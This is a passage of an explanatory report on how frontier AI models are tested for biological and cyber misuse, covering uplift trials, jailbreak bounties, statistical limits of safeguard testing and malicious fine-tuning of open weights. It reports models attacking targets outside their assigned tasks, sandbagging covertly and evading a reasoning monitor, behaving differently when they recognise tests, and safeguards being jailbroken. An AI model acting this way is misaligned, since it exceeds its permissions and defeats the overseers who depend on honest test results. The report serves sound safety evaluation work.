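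Such sessions have produced alarming accounts of what models can do. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) summarises biosecurity experts' interviews with the New York Times. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, said that a chatbot described how to make a known pathogen resist treatment, worked out a way to release it, and gave steps he had not asked for. He said the company added safeguards after his test, but he thought they were insufficient. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, reported answers that combined scientific knowledge with strategic planning, and other researchers confirmed this.

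Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected publicly available information and didn't enable real-world harm, though they acknowledged continuing risks. Probing can't settle this disagreement because it has no comparison group. Relman's session doesn't show how far he would have got in the same time with a search engine and scientific papers. He also already understands the subject, so he can tell whether an answer would work, but he may get better answers than a novice would because he knows what to ask. The chatbot gave some steps he hadn't asked for, though, which suggests that a user might not always need to know the right question.

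Probing takes so much skilled labour that the institute usually tests each scenario only once, which makes it hard to tell a lucky answer from a dependable one. The result may also change with another specialist or more time. Probing is good for finding dangers that nobody had written a question about, but estimating their size requires a comparison.

### Comparing people with and without the model

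In a controlled trial of uplift, researchers randomly give some people access to a model and let the others use only ordinary tools. Both groups attempt the same tasks, and the difference in their results estimates the model's contribution. Early trials tested planning, using models that are now long out of date. In January 2024, OpenAI published a study of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Average accuracy scores were higher with GPT-4, by 0.88 points out of ten for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. That year RAND, a US research institute, also found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without language models.

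Zhang, Knight and colleagues found a much larger effect with the models of mid-2025. They gave biology novices eight sets of difficult computer-based tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to several leading models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The assisted novices beat experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. But the study was small. Ten people did the written and multiple-choice tasks, alternating between working with and without AI, and another 47 did the programming tasks.

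The models often did better on their own than the novices did with them, which suggests that the novices weren't using them effectively. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) found a similar gap in medicine. Models working alone identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, while people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group. Testing a model alone can therefore greatly overstate what an untrained person will achieve with it, though people may get better at using the models.

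Trials are easier to run when researchers can safely produce a mild form of the harm. A researcher studying persuasion can have a model argue with volunteers and measure whether they change their minds, which is very close to the effect a propagandist wants. METR lists political persuasion among the subjects of the first large trials in 2025. For biological weapons, researchers have to use harmless tasks that require similar skills.

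### The 2025 laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether the advantage on paper carried over to the laboratory. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with at most two weeks of relevant practical experience. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. From June to August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, calls it the largest and longest in-person randomised trial of AI in biology in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

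The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet only. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Everyone had a four-hour lesson in using language models before learning their group. Participants received goals but no scientific instructions, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group had produced each sample.

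The five tasks were handling small volumes of liquid accurately, growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring a quantity of RNA. The middle three formed the "core sequence", which stood in for the process of making a virus from its known genetic code. The researchers used unrelated, harmless materials for the different tasks, so the results couldn't be combined into anything dangerous. Before the trial began, they registered completion of the core sequence as their main measure.

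| Outcome | Internet and AI | Internet only | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
| Succeeded at cell culture, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Succeeded at cell culture, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 0.025 |

The P value is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the AI group if the models made no difference. By the usual standard of 0.05, AI had no significant effect on the main measure or on any single task across all 153 participants. The cell-culture result became significant only when the researchers left out the 25 people who had missed too many sessions. That comparison is weaker because the people who kept attending in one group may have differed from those in the other. The researchers also didn't adjust for the fact that it was one of several comparisons.

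Other measures pointed towards a modest benefit. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the other group. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. Because so few people completed the hardest tasks, the researchers added an analysis they had not planned in advance, combining the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Given the data and the model's assumptions, the true ratio has a 95% chance of lying in that range, which includes both a moderate decrease and a large increase. They estimated an 85.5% probability that AI provided any benefit.

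### How large an effect could the trial have missed?

The researchers designed the trial to detect a much bigger difference. They assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. In a separate survey, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27% for the two groups. So few participants completed the sequence that two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

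With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed at least 13, or 17% of its members, for the difference to be statistically significant under the researchers' test. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the sequence, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Doubling the odds would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. If AI had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance of detection would have been 73%. At a true rate of 22%, the trial would still have missed the effect a little less than one time in five.

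Those figures describe the trial's sensitivity before anyone knew the results, which narrow the range considerably. If AI had raised the success rate to 22%, a group of 77 would almost never have had as few as four successes. By a standard calculation, four successes are compatible with a true rate between roughly 2% and 13%. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not help novices like these by a very large amount. But it doesn't rule out that AI doubled their chances, which could matter a great deal if many people tried.

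### Was it the hands or the advice?

One explanation for the weak result is that the work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. A chatbot can describe how healthy cells look, but a beginner may need to see them. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. The AI group's confidence in its models fell between the second and eighth weeks, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

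Bad advice was also a problem. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told the Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks to see how much this had mattered, focusing on the DNA task. Participants in that task had to choose the right pieces and method before doing any practical work. Making these choices needed no manual skill, and a good model should have been able to help.

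The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly, but many of them had asked for several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four more used the wrong method. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate for the practical part was therefore about 41%, instead of the 21% implied by the original count.

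So some failures that looked like a lack of laboratory skill had begun with a wrong choice at the computer. The higher figure may be an overestimate, though, because people who noticed bad advice and chose the right DNA may also have been more careful at the bench. The reanalysis can't show that the others would have done as well with a correct plan.

Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that had misled participants, and that they handle badly worded questions better. This suggests a new trial might find more uplift. But nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models, so the best evidence on practical help to novices comes from models that developers have since replaced.

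Time is a large part of the reason, since the trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work and the companies released four new frontier models while it was running. It cost $1.9 million, which METR compares with an estimated $0.4 million for the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year, with several models in each, and using the results to check the quicker tests that developers run before every release. The proposal assumes that developers can still tighten a model's safeguards if a later trial shows that they need to, which they can't do once the model's weights are published.

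### Tasks that the model carries out itself

A user may need little skill if the model can act on its own. Evaluators test this ability by connecting the model to software tools and giving it a job with many steps. The AI Security Institute often uses "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a computer system the testers have prepared and find a hidden piece of text. Success is easy to check because the model either finds the text or doesn't, and testers can make the challenges as long and complex as they like.

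These tests suit cybersecurity because the practice target can run the same kind of software as a real one. A cyber challenge can include almost all the technical work, whereas a biology exam leaves out the laboratory. But testers choose the target and may leave out things a real intruder would face, such as staff who notice the attack and respond. Results can also vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity, and the institute warns that a low score in one area isn't enough to judge how much a model could help in another. The institute hadn't decided whether to put more effort into narrow tasks or into larger, more realistic ones.

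The results also depend on how many attempts the model gets. Suppose a model succeeds one time in 20 and each attempt is independent. It has about a 23% chance of at least one success in five attempts and more than 99% in a hundred. A patient attacker with money for computing might make a hundred attempts on a practice system, but the defenders of a real target might notice the first few failures and block the rest. Testers therefore need to decide what kind of attacker to assume before they can say whether such a model is dangerous. They must also give the model suitable tools and instructions, because poor ones make it look less capable than it is.

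Biologists have begun to build similar tests. *ABC-Bench* (2026) includes a task in which a model writes instructions for a laboratory robot that handles liquids. The models wrote valid instructions, but a valid program can still fail with real liquids, so the researchers also tested OpenAI's o4-mini with a real robot and harmless DNA. A human assistant set up the robot, prompted the model, photographed the equipment for it and told it where the materials were, so the experiment didn't test whether the model could do laboratory work independently. If robots take over more of the handling, a lack of manual skill, like that of the novices in the Boston trial, may become less of an obstacle.

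### From a test result to an actual attack

Evaluators can tell little about a model's danger from a test result until they specify who would use the model. James Zhang's master's project at Tsinghua University, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), suggests describing a possible attacker by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment and other infrastructure, money and time. Evaluators would write down their assumptions about each before running a test, so that they couldn't choose an attacker afterwards who makes the result seem harmless or frightening.

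Developers' policies are often vague about what kind of attacker they have in mind. James Zhang examined the policies of 12 companies as of April 2026. Magic, an AI developer, described an attacker with the talent of a computer-science undergraduate, three months and $1 million to spend on computing. Others used phrases such as "low-skilled actor" without defining them, and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker for either weapons or cyberattacks. A trial like the one by Hong and colleagues measures how much a model helps a novice who works alone for eight weeks. It doesn't measure how much the same model would help a team of trained biologists, who need less help and can better judge the answers. METR's article argues for trials with such experts but says they would probably be much harder to design. Expert teams are difficult to recruit, and success at new research is harder to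 define than success at a known procedure.

Experts also have to consider what an attacker needs besides the model. Participants in the Boston trial had a fully equipped laboratory and materials, and they didn't have to buy anything, hide their work or combine the separate tasks into one project. Each extra requirement lowers the chance of success. When the researchers planned the trial, they assumed that members of the internet group would have a 53% chance of success at cell culture, 58.5% at joining DNA and 42% at producing the virus. They expected only 18.8% to manage all three, even after allowing for the fact that people who do well at one task tend to do well at another. A real attack would have more stages, and a model that helps greatly with one of them may hardly change the outcome if the attacker fails at the next.

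Some of these barriers are getting lower. SFist notes that scientific protocols are widely available online, that companies sell synthetic DNA, and that people can hire others to do parts of the laboratory work and use a chatbot to help coordinate them. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so a lack of experience offers weak protection. The Boston trial partly supports this argument. More than half of the people without AI learned to grow human cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard without a teacher. But very few completed the whole core sequence, even though they had everything they needed.

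The cell culture results also show why testers need to compare a model with other tools. With a model's help, 69% of the novices grew human cells, but 55% of those with a search engine and YouTube did too. A test of the AI group alone would have missed that most of this success was possible without the model. However, a small increase in a small probability may still be serious if the harm is large enough, or if a model reaches millions of people and a few of them are willing to try.

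No experiment can measure that last step, so researchers have asked forecasters to estimate it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future version of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. The smaller increase in risk makes sense if laboratory skill is only one of several obstacles. Their estimates of biological risk also moved closer together after they saw the Boston results and one another's forecasts. The evidence may have resolved some disagreements, but people who see each other's answers tend to converge anyway.

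## What does a test result say about abuse after release?

A few dozen people may test a model for a few weeks before release, but millions can use it for as long as they like afterward, and some of them will try to abuse it. Relying on a test result therefore means predicting the outcome of a very large number of attempts from a small number made under different conditions. The prediction can be too reassuring if attackers find something the testers missed, or too alarming if the test made the model look more dangerous than it is. Both errors are easiest to see in safeguard tests, where somebody either gets past the protections or doesn't.

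### How long do safeguards hold against experts?

Testers often look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats a model's safeguards for most harmful requests in a domain. Someone trying to build a weapon would need help with many steps, so such a method would help them far more than a single harmful answer.

In February 2025 Anthropic reported on a bounty programme to test new filters that screen what users ask its Claude models and what the models reply. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded. But the filters blocked too many harmless requests and used a lot of computing power. Anthropic then let the public attack a less restrictive version for about a week. This time 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying,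 and four passed all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

Government testers have had more success. The UK's AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks for every system it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). The answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. But the effort required varied greatly between two tests on biological misuse, which involved systems released six months apart. The institute's experts broke one system in 10 minutes and needed over seven hours to break the other. The system that took 10 minutes had a weakness that was already public, while the other required a new attack, which the institute thought would take a novice far longer to develop.

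The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the difference as "a roughly 40-fold improvement". That ratio comes from only two systems and one of the best-defended subjects, so it doesn't measure the whole industry's progress. Other recent systems could be broken with simple jailbreaks that anyone could look up. The same model was often much easier to break on subjects other than biology, and some models answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak. More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack. In data from a public attack competition, general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance. The institute thinks resistance depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defences.

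The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), published in May, reported that the institute's red team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. The earlier seven-hour test was about biology, where defences are usually stronger, so the shorter time doesn't mean that safeguards have weakened. Xander Davies, who leads the team, said that companies try to fix the problems it finds and then report back.

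CAISI, the institute's US counterpart, has also found weaknesses, according to Rozen and Godoy's 2026 Reuters article, *What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft*. CAISI's staff got around Anthropic's safety mechanisms in several ways, and Anthropic said it had patched the weaknesses. The staff also investigated a flaw in ChatGPT Agent that could have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and pose as the user on other websites. Because the user would have been the victim, testers who only checked how the agent handled harmful requests from its user could have missed the flaw.

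Developers' own jailbreak tests usually produce percentages instead of hours. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such comparisons can overstate the newer model's improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fixed set of jailbreaks that other AI models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected those models to do badly on it. To check whether Astra could resist unfamiliar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking program that it had not used in training. It also ran automated attackers that adapted to Astra's answers, and counted the defence as successful only if every attempt failed.

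OpenAI ran these tests without the filters that protect the live service, so a real user would face more obstacles. But they could also keep trying. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 59%.

### What does it mean to find nothing?

When every attempt fails, testers can still calculate an upper bound on the true success rate. Suppose every attempt has the same chance *p* of success, and no attempt affects another. The chance that all *n* attempts fail is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this equal to 0.05. If the true rate were any higher, the testers would have had more than a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. For large *n*, the bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 failures in a row, for example, the true success rate could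 still be as high as about 3%.

The same formula works for hours of effort. If testers spend 4,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, the upper bound is 3/4,000 successes an hour, or about one every 1,333 hours. A popular model might face a million hours of attack after its release, and at that rate attackers would succeed 750 times. Lowering the bound to one success per million hours would take three million hours of testing without a success, or about a year of full-time work for 1,500 people.

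The bound is the highest rate that fits the evidence reasonably well, and the true rate may be far lower. In Anthropic's first test, 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak gave a bound of 0.001 an hour, or 3.7 successes in 3,700 hours. In the second test, the public found one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours. The two results are therefore compatible, even if we ignore that Anthropic changed the filters between the tests.

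Real attempts are not independent, though, and some of the reasons make the bound too low. Testers who have read the same research tend to try similar things, and we may learn little more from a hundred variations on one idea than from a single attempt. Effort also accumulates. In the AI Security Institute's seven-hour success, each hour built on the last, and if 20 people each give up after two hours, we learn little about someone who persists for a month. Finally, a person who finds a jailbreak can publish it for others to use, so there may be many more abuses than discoveries.

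Other differences make the bound too high. Professional testers are more skilled than most attackers, and developers sometimes tell them how the filters work. A test may also leave out account bans, which would force a real attacker to keep starting again. After the test, a developer may strengthen the filters, which makes the estimate too high, or loosen them to stop blocking harmless requests, which makes it too low.

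We have no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. The calculation is still useful for checking bold claims, because a few thousand hours of testing without a jailbreak are far too few to show that finding one would take a million hours.

### Could someone get more out of the model?

Capability tests have a similar limit, because a poor result may only mean that the testers didn't get the best out of the model. Testers try to draw out its best performance, a process called elicitation, by trying different prompts and settings, fine-tuning the model, getting around its refusals, or building a scaffold (software that gives the model tools and helps it work through a long job). In its account of its first year, the AI Security Institute admitted it had a long way to go before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a well-motivated attacker could.

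In one experiment, staff at the AI Security Institute spent two weeks improving the scaffold for a cybersecurity agent, using a separate set of practice tasks. The new scaffold outperformed the previous best one with the same underlying model. In 2026 the institute also reported that raising the limits standard tests place on an agent's computing changed both the agents' measured capability and the apparent speed of progress in AI. A low score may therefore reflect the tester's budget, and a criminal group or a state could have a bigger one.

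Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who can use only the commercial version of a model may also face query limits that leave them too few results for a statistically reliable conclusion. OpenAI had much better access to its own model, Astra, but it still called its capability results a lower bound, which other people might exceed with more prompting, further training, longer runs or a different scaffold.

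### The tested version and the released one

Outside testers often receive a checkpoint while the developer is still working on the model. Apollo Research tested a "near-final" version of Astra. SecureBio tested a pre-release checkpoint, a helpful-only version and two versions with safeguards. Later training can make the released model more capable than the tested one, as happened with GPT-4, and later work on safeguards can make it harder to abuse.

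Models can also change after release. OpenAI warns that its latest scores for older models may come from later versions of those models and differ from the scores it published at launch. Two people who test a model under the same name may therefore have tested different versions. The test set-up can also be wrong. OpenAI revised Astra's health scores 19 days after release because it had misconfigured the evaluation.

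A less obvious mismatch is that a helpful-only model may differ from the released model in its abilities as well as its safeguards. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, explain that developers may train a model to be useful and to refuse harmful requests at the same time. There may then be no earlier version without safeguards to test, so the developer has to make one specially, and the extra training could affect its abilities. On three new tests of biological prediction, Astra's helpful-only version did better than the ordinary model on two and worse on one. Neither version crossed OpenAI's threshold on any of them, so the choice of version made no difference, but if scores were closer to a threshold, it could determine whether OpenAI considered the model dangerous.

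A developer can narrow the gap by repeating the quicker tests on the final version, with the exact filters and tools that customers will use. The slower tests are harder to repeat, and nobody is likely to run another eight-week laboratory trial because of a late change to a model.

### Tools, methods and abuses that come later

Even a perfect test of the released version can become out of date. In late 2024, the best scaffolds built by outside developers raised models' average success rate on SWE-bench, a set of software engineering tasks, by almost 40%. The AI Security Institute found that a new model with only a simple scaffold had never matched the best agent built on the previous generation. Recent results suggest the difference may be shrinking, but the institute couldn't tell whether scaffolds had become less important or the test had become too easy. Earlier results may also no longer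 apply when a company connects a model to web search or lets customers fine-tune it. Bowen and colleagues reported in 2025 that Google let customers fine-tune its Gemini 1.5 models without restrictions on the data, which made the safeguards trivial to remove. Testing how well the ordinary chatbot refused harmful requests would have revealed little about that risk.

People also invent new kinds of abuse, and testers can only look for the ones they have thought of. OpenAI's biology tests for novices are based on the hypothesis that practical laboratory skill and troubleshooting are among the main obstacles to an attack. If somebody found a method of attack that needed little of either, the tests could miss it. The AI Security Institute has found uneven protection even within a single category of misuse, so testing a few examples from a category doesn't show that the rest are covered.

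Tests often appear only after something has gone wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then built a test that gave models extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier target outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted targets in 55.4% of cases at its highest reasoning effort, while Astra never did. OpenAI warned against reading too much into Astra's perfect score, because the test used only two planted services and unusually difficult problems. The models themselves caused the harm in this incident, but a new form of abuse could surprise testers in the same way.

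### When a model recognises the test

A model may recognise that someone is testing it, which is called evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. It might refuse a harmful request in the test that it would answer for a real customer, making its safeguards look stronger than they are. It might also sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on a test of dangerous abilities, making it look less useful to an abuser than it is.

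Testers usually measure evaluation awareness by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that the share of cases with such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run. In 2026, Apollo tested Astra and found them in 41.1% of samples at a high level of reasoning effort, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at the highest level. Because of Astra's rates and only three days of testing, Apollo concluded that the model's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about how well behaved it was.

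We can't treat the 2025 and 2026 figures as a single trend, because the rate depends heavily on the test. OpenAI also tested Astra on 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, with another AI model simulating the tools. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation in 9.6% of these cases, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original conversations. Realistic material seems to lower the rate.

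OpenAI then checked whether this awareness could explain Astra's better behaviour in the simulation. Across all tasks, Astra had about 53% fewer serious flags for misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded all cases where either model's reasoning showed awareness, the difference was about 57%. So awareness expressed in the models' reasoning probably doesn't explain the improvement. But the check can't detect a model that recognises a test without writing anything about it.

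Past tests show little sign of models sandbagging, or doing badly on purpose, but at least one model can do it in ways that are hard to detect. The AI Security Institute searched more than 2,700 records of its past tests and found no model reasoning about sandbagging, although a few models noticed they were being tested and acted differently. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to reliably catch a model that tried to sandbag covertly. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that it would sandbag without being told to.

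Evaluation awareness can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In a simulation that the AI Security Institute designed, Astra attacked software projects outside its assigned task in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly forbade it. In its reasoning, Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, and it sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it knows the environment is fake, these results overstate the danger. The institute hadn't yet established whether that was the case, and it noted that other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before doing something they shouldn't.

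### Tests that overstate the danger

Some false alarms come from how testers count refusals. A refusal doesn't show whether the model knew the answer, so OpenAI reports a second score that treats every refusal as a correct answer. This gives an upper limit on what the model might know. On a 60-question test of practical biological knowledge, Astra scored 63.33% without this adjustment and 90% with it, so it crossed the 80% threshold only because of the adjustment.

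SecureBio instead leaves refusals out of the calculation. Under its method, Astra would score 86% on OpenAI's biology test (38 right out of about 44 answered), which is still above the threshold. On a test with more refusals or a lower score, the two methods could disagree about whether a model passes the threshold, so a reader needs to know which one the testers used.

A test score can also reflect memory instead of skill if the model saw the questions or answers during training, a problem known as contamination. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that the score was inflated. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used a different one it had memorized. OpenAI then built a version of the test with flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did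 much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two previously unknown flaws, so concern about its abilities was justified even though the perfect score may have been misleading.

A test can also give away the answer. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, models had to find the proteins that would bind to a target without knowing how many there were. Some early versions of Astra worked out that there was only one, because a label in the computer environment contained the phrase "single_true". OpenAI has retired the test, and the leak evidently gave Astra little help, since its final score was zero. Testers can cause a similar problem if they improve their prompts on questions they later use for scoring. The AI Security Institute avoids this by using separate questions for each task.

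Safeguard tests can also overstate danger. The AI Security Institute warns that its jailbreak times are based on whether a model complies with a harmful request, and that a compliant answer may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to follow. Charnock and colleagues argue that better access would reduce both false alarms and missed dangers, because evaluators could rerun tests and would have more information to interpret the results. A false alarm can keep a useful model off the market or lead a company to tighten its filters until they block legitimate research.

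### Allowing for the errors

Developers can leave a safety margin by acting before a test result reaches a dangerous level. Bowen and colleagues recommend treating results as lower bounds and making cautious decisions. OpenAI similarly counts refusals as correct answers. It treats Astra as "High" risk in biology because three of four tests crossed their thresholds after this adjustment, though it acknowledges that laboratory trials might eventually change that conclusion. The size of the margin is hard to choose. If a better scaffold can raise success by 40%, a margin of 10% is too small, but nobody can measure in advance how much a future scaffold will add. A larger margin also produces more false alarms.

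Another response is to test each model both with and without its safeguards, and report both results. Bowen and colleagues set out what each combination would mean:

| Dangerous abilities without safeguards? | Reliable refusals with safeguards? | Their conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Probably safe to release, even as downloadable weights |
| No | No | May be safe to release, but the safeguards need work before a more capable model arrives |
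| Yes | Yes | May be safe as a restricted closed release, if the company protects the weights from theft |
| Yes | No | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

They illustrated this with four models from 2024, using questions about chemistry relevant to weapons. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o answered 70–75% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. But when the researchers asked openly dangerous questions, GPT-4o complied with about half and o1 with only 10–15%. A report on ability alone would have made the two models look equally risky. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied about as often as o1 but answered fewer multiple-choice questions correctly, 55% and 45% respectively.

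The conclusions depended on what level of accuracy the researchers considered too dangerous. GPT-4o needed better safeguards before release if 60% was too high, but all four models could be released if anything up to 80% was acceptable. The study used only 39 openly dangerous questions, so a model that complied with five of them could have a true compliance rate anywhere from about 5% to 27%. The researchers also had no access to versions of the models without safeguards, so they estimated ability from questions that the ordinary models would answer. They presented the results to illustrate the method, not to judge the models.

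Critics of double reporting say that a company needs only one good argument for safety, because a model without dangerous abilities hardly needs refusals, and reliable safeguards keep dangerous abilities from doing much harm. Bowen and colleagues reply that refusal tests on a harmless model show whether the same safeguards are ready for a more dangerous successor, and that capability tests show what would happen if the safeguards failed. The evidence especially supports their second point, since the AI Security Institute has broken the safeguards of every system it tested. Bowen and colleagues accept another objection, that a version without safeguards would be worth stealing, but think strict security can deal with that risk.

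In early 2025 they found that companies rarely reported both results. OpenAI did so for o1, but Anthropic reported only on versions that rarely refused requests, and Google only on models with safeguards. Meta's public account of its chemical, biological and nuclear testing for Llama 3.1 was a single sentence that didn't make clear which version it had tested. OpenAI's 2026 system card for Astra covers both capabilities and resistance to jailbreaks, and includes SecureBio's tests with and without safeguards. Having both results is more informative than having one, but testers can underestimate both.

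Developers can also keep testing after release. The AI Security Institute suggests doing so when a model gains a major feature, such as web search or fine-tuning, and when outsiders discover a new jailbreak or build a better scaffold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company tests Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, which should prevent an old weakness from returning unnoticed. The company also uses automated attackers to search for new jailbreaks.

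Monitoring shows what people really do with the model, which no test can. OpenAI runs later checks for abuse, and it can make Astra more cautious with users it considers high-risk. But a company can count only the abuse it detects, so finding none doesn't prove there was none. Reading the model's reasoning may also become less useful. OpenAI reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. In one experiment, Astra wrote less reasoning when told that a monitor would read it, and the monitor missed more of its attacks. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught all of the attacks.

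## How is a model tested if its weights will be published?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer filter requests, monitor users or withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. In April 2025, outsiders found that an update to GPT-4o made it flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published that August. By the time the paper was written, people were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month.

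Refusals offer little protection either. People have shared thousands of text models fine-tuned to disable their safeguards, and modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can at best make this burdensome. An attacker who has the weights doesn't need a jailbreak, so the time a red team takes to find one is a poor measure of the risk.

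Testers therefore have to examine the most dangerous version a capable adversary could make from the published weights. Developers used to run easier tests. Google and Meta estimated the possible harms of their Gemma and Llama 3 models from how often the released versions refused unsafe requests, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025).

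### How OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss dangerous

OpenAI postponed the release of gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing, as Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel recount in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* To help decide whether to release it, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained a near-final checkpoint of the larger of the two gpt-oss models to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, which they call malicious fine-tuning. They left out AI self-improvement, the third danger in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, because the model was far from the "High" threshold and a little more training was unlikely to get it there.

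The testers of gpt-oss imagined an adversary with technical expertise, good model-training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data and at least a million dollars for computing. This adversary could not build such a model from scratch but could train an existing one much further.

The researchers first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing unsafe requests. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the kind of answer its trainer wants, and rewarded gpt-oss for complying. Afterwards it refused almost nothing, and its general abilities had not declined.

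They then tried to make it more capable. For biology, they trained the model to search the web while it reasoned. They also gave it specialist questions and had it find mistakes that o3, another OpenAI model, had inserted into laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, giving it hacking tools and a browser that blocked pages containing the solutions.

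OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High threshold in both fields, so the researchers compared gpt-oss with o3, using a helpful-only version of o3 in biology. They also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

| Biology test | What the model has to do | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with the open-weight models |
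|---|---|---|---|
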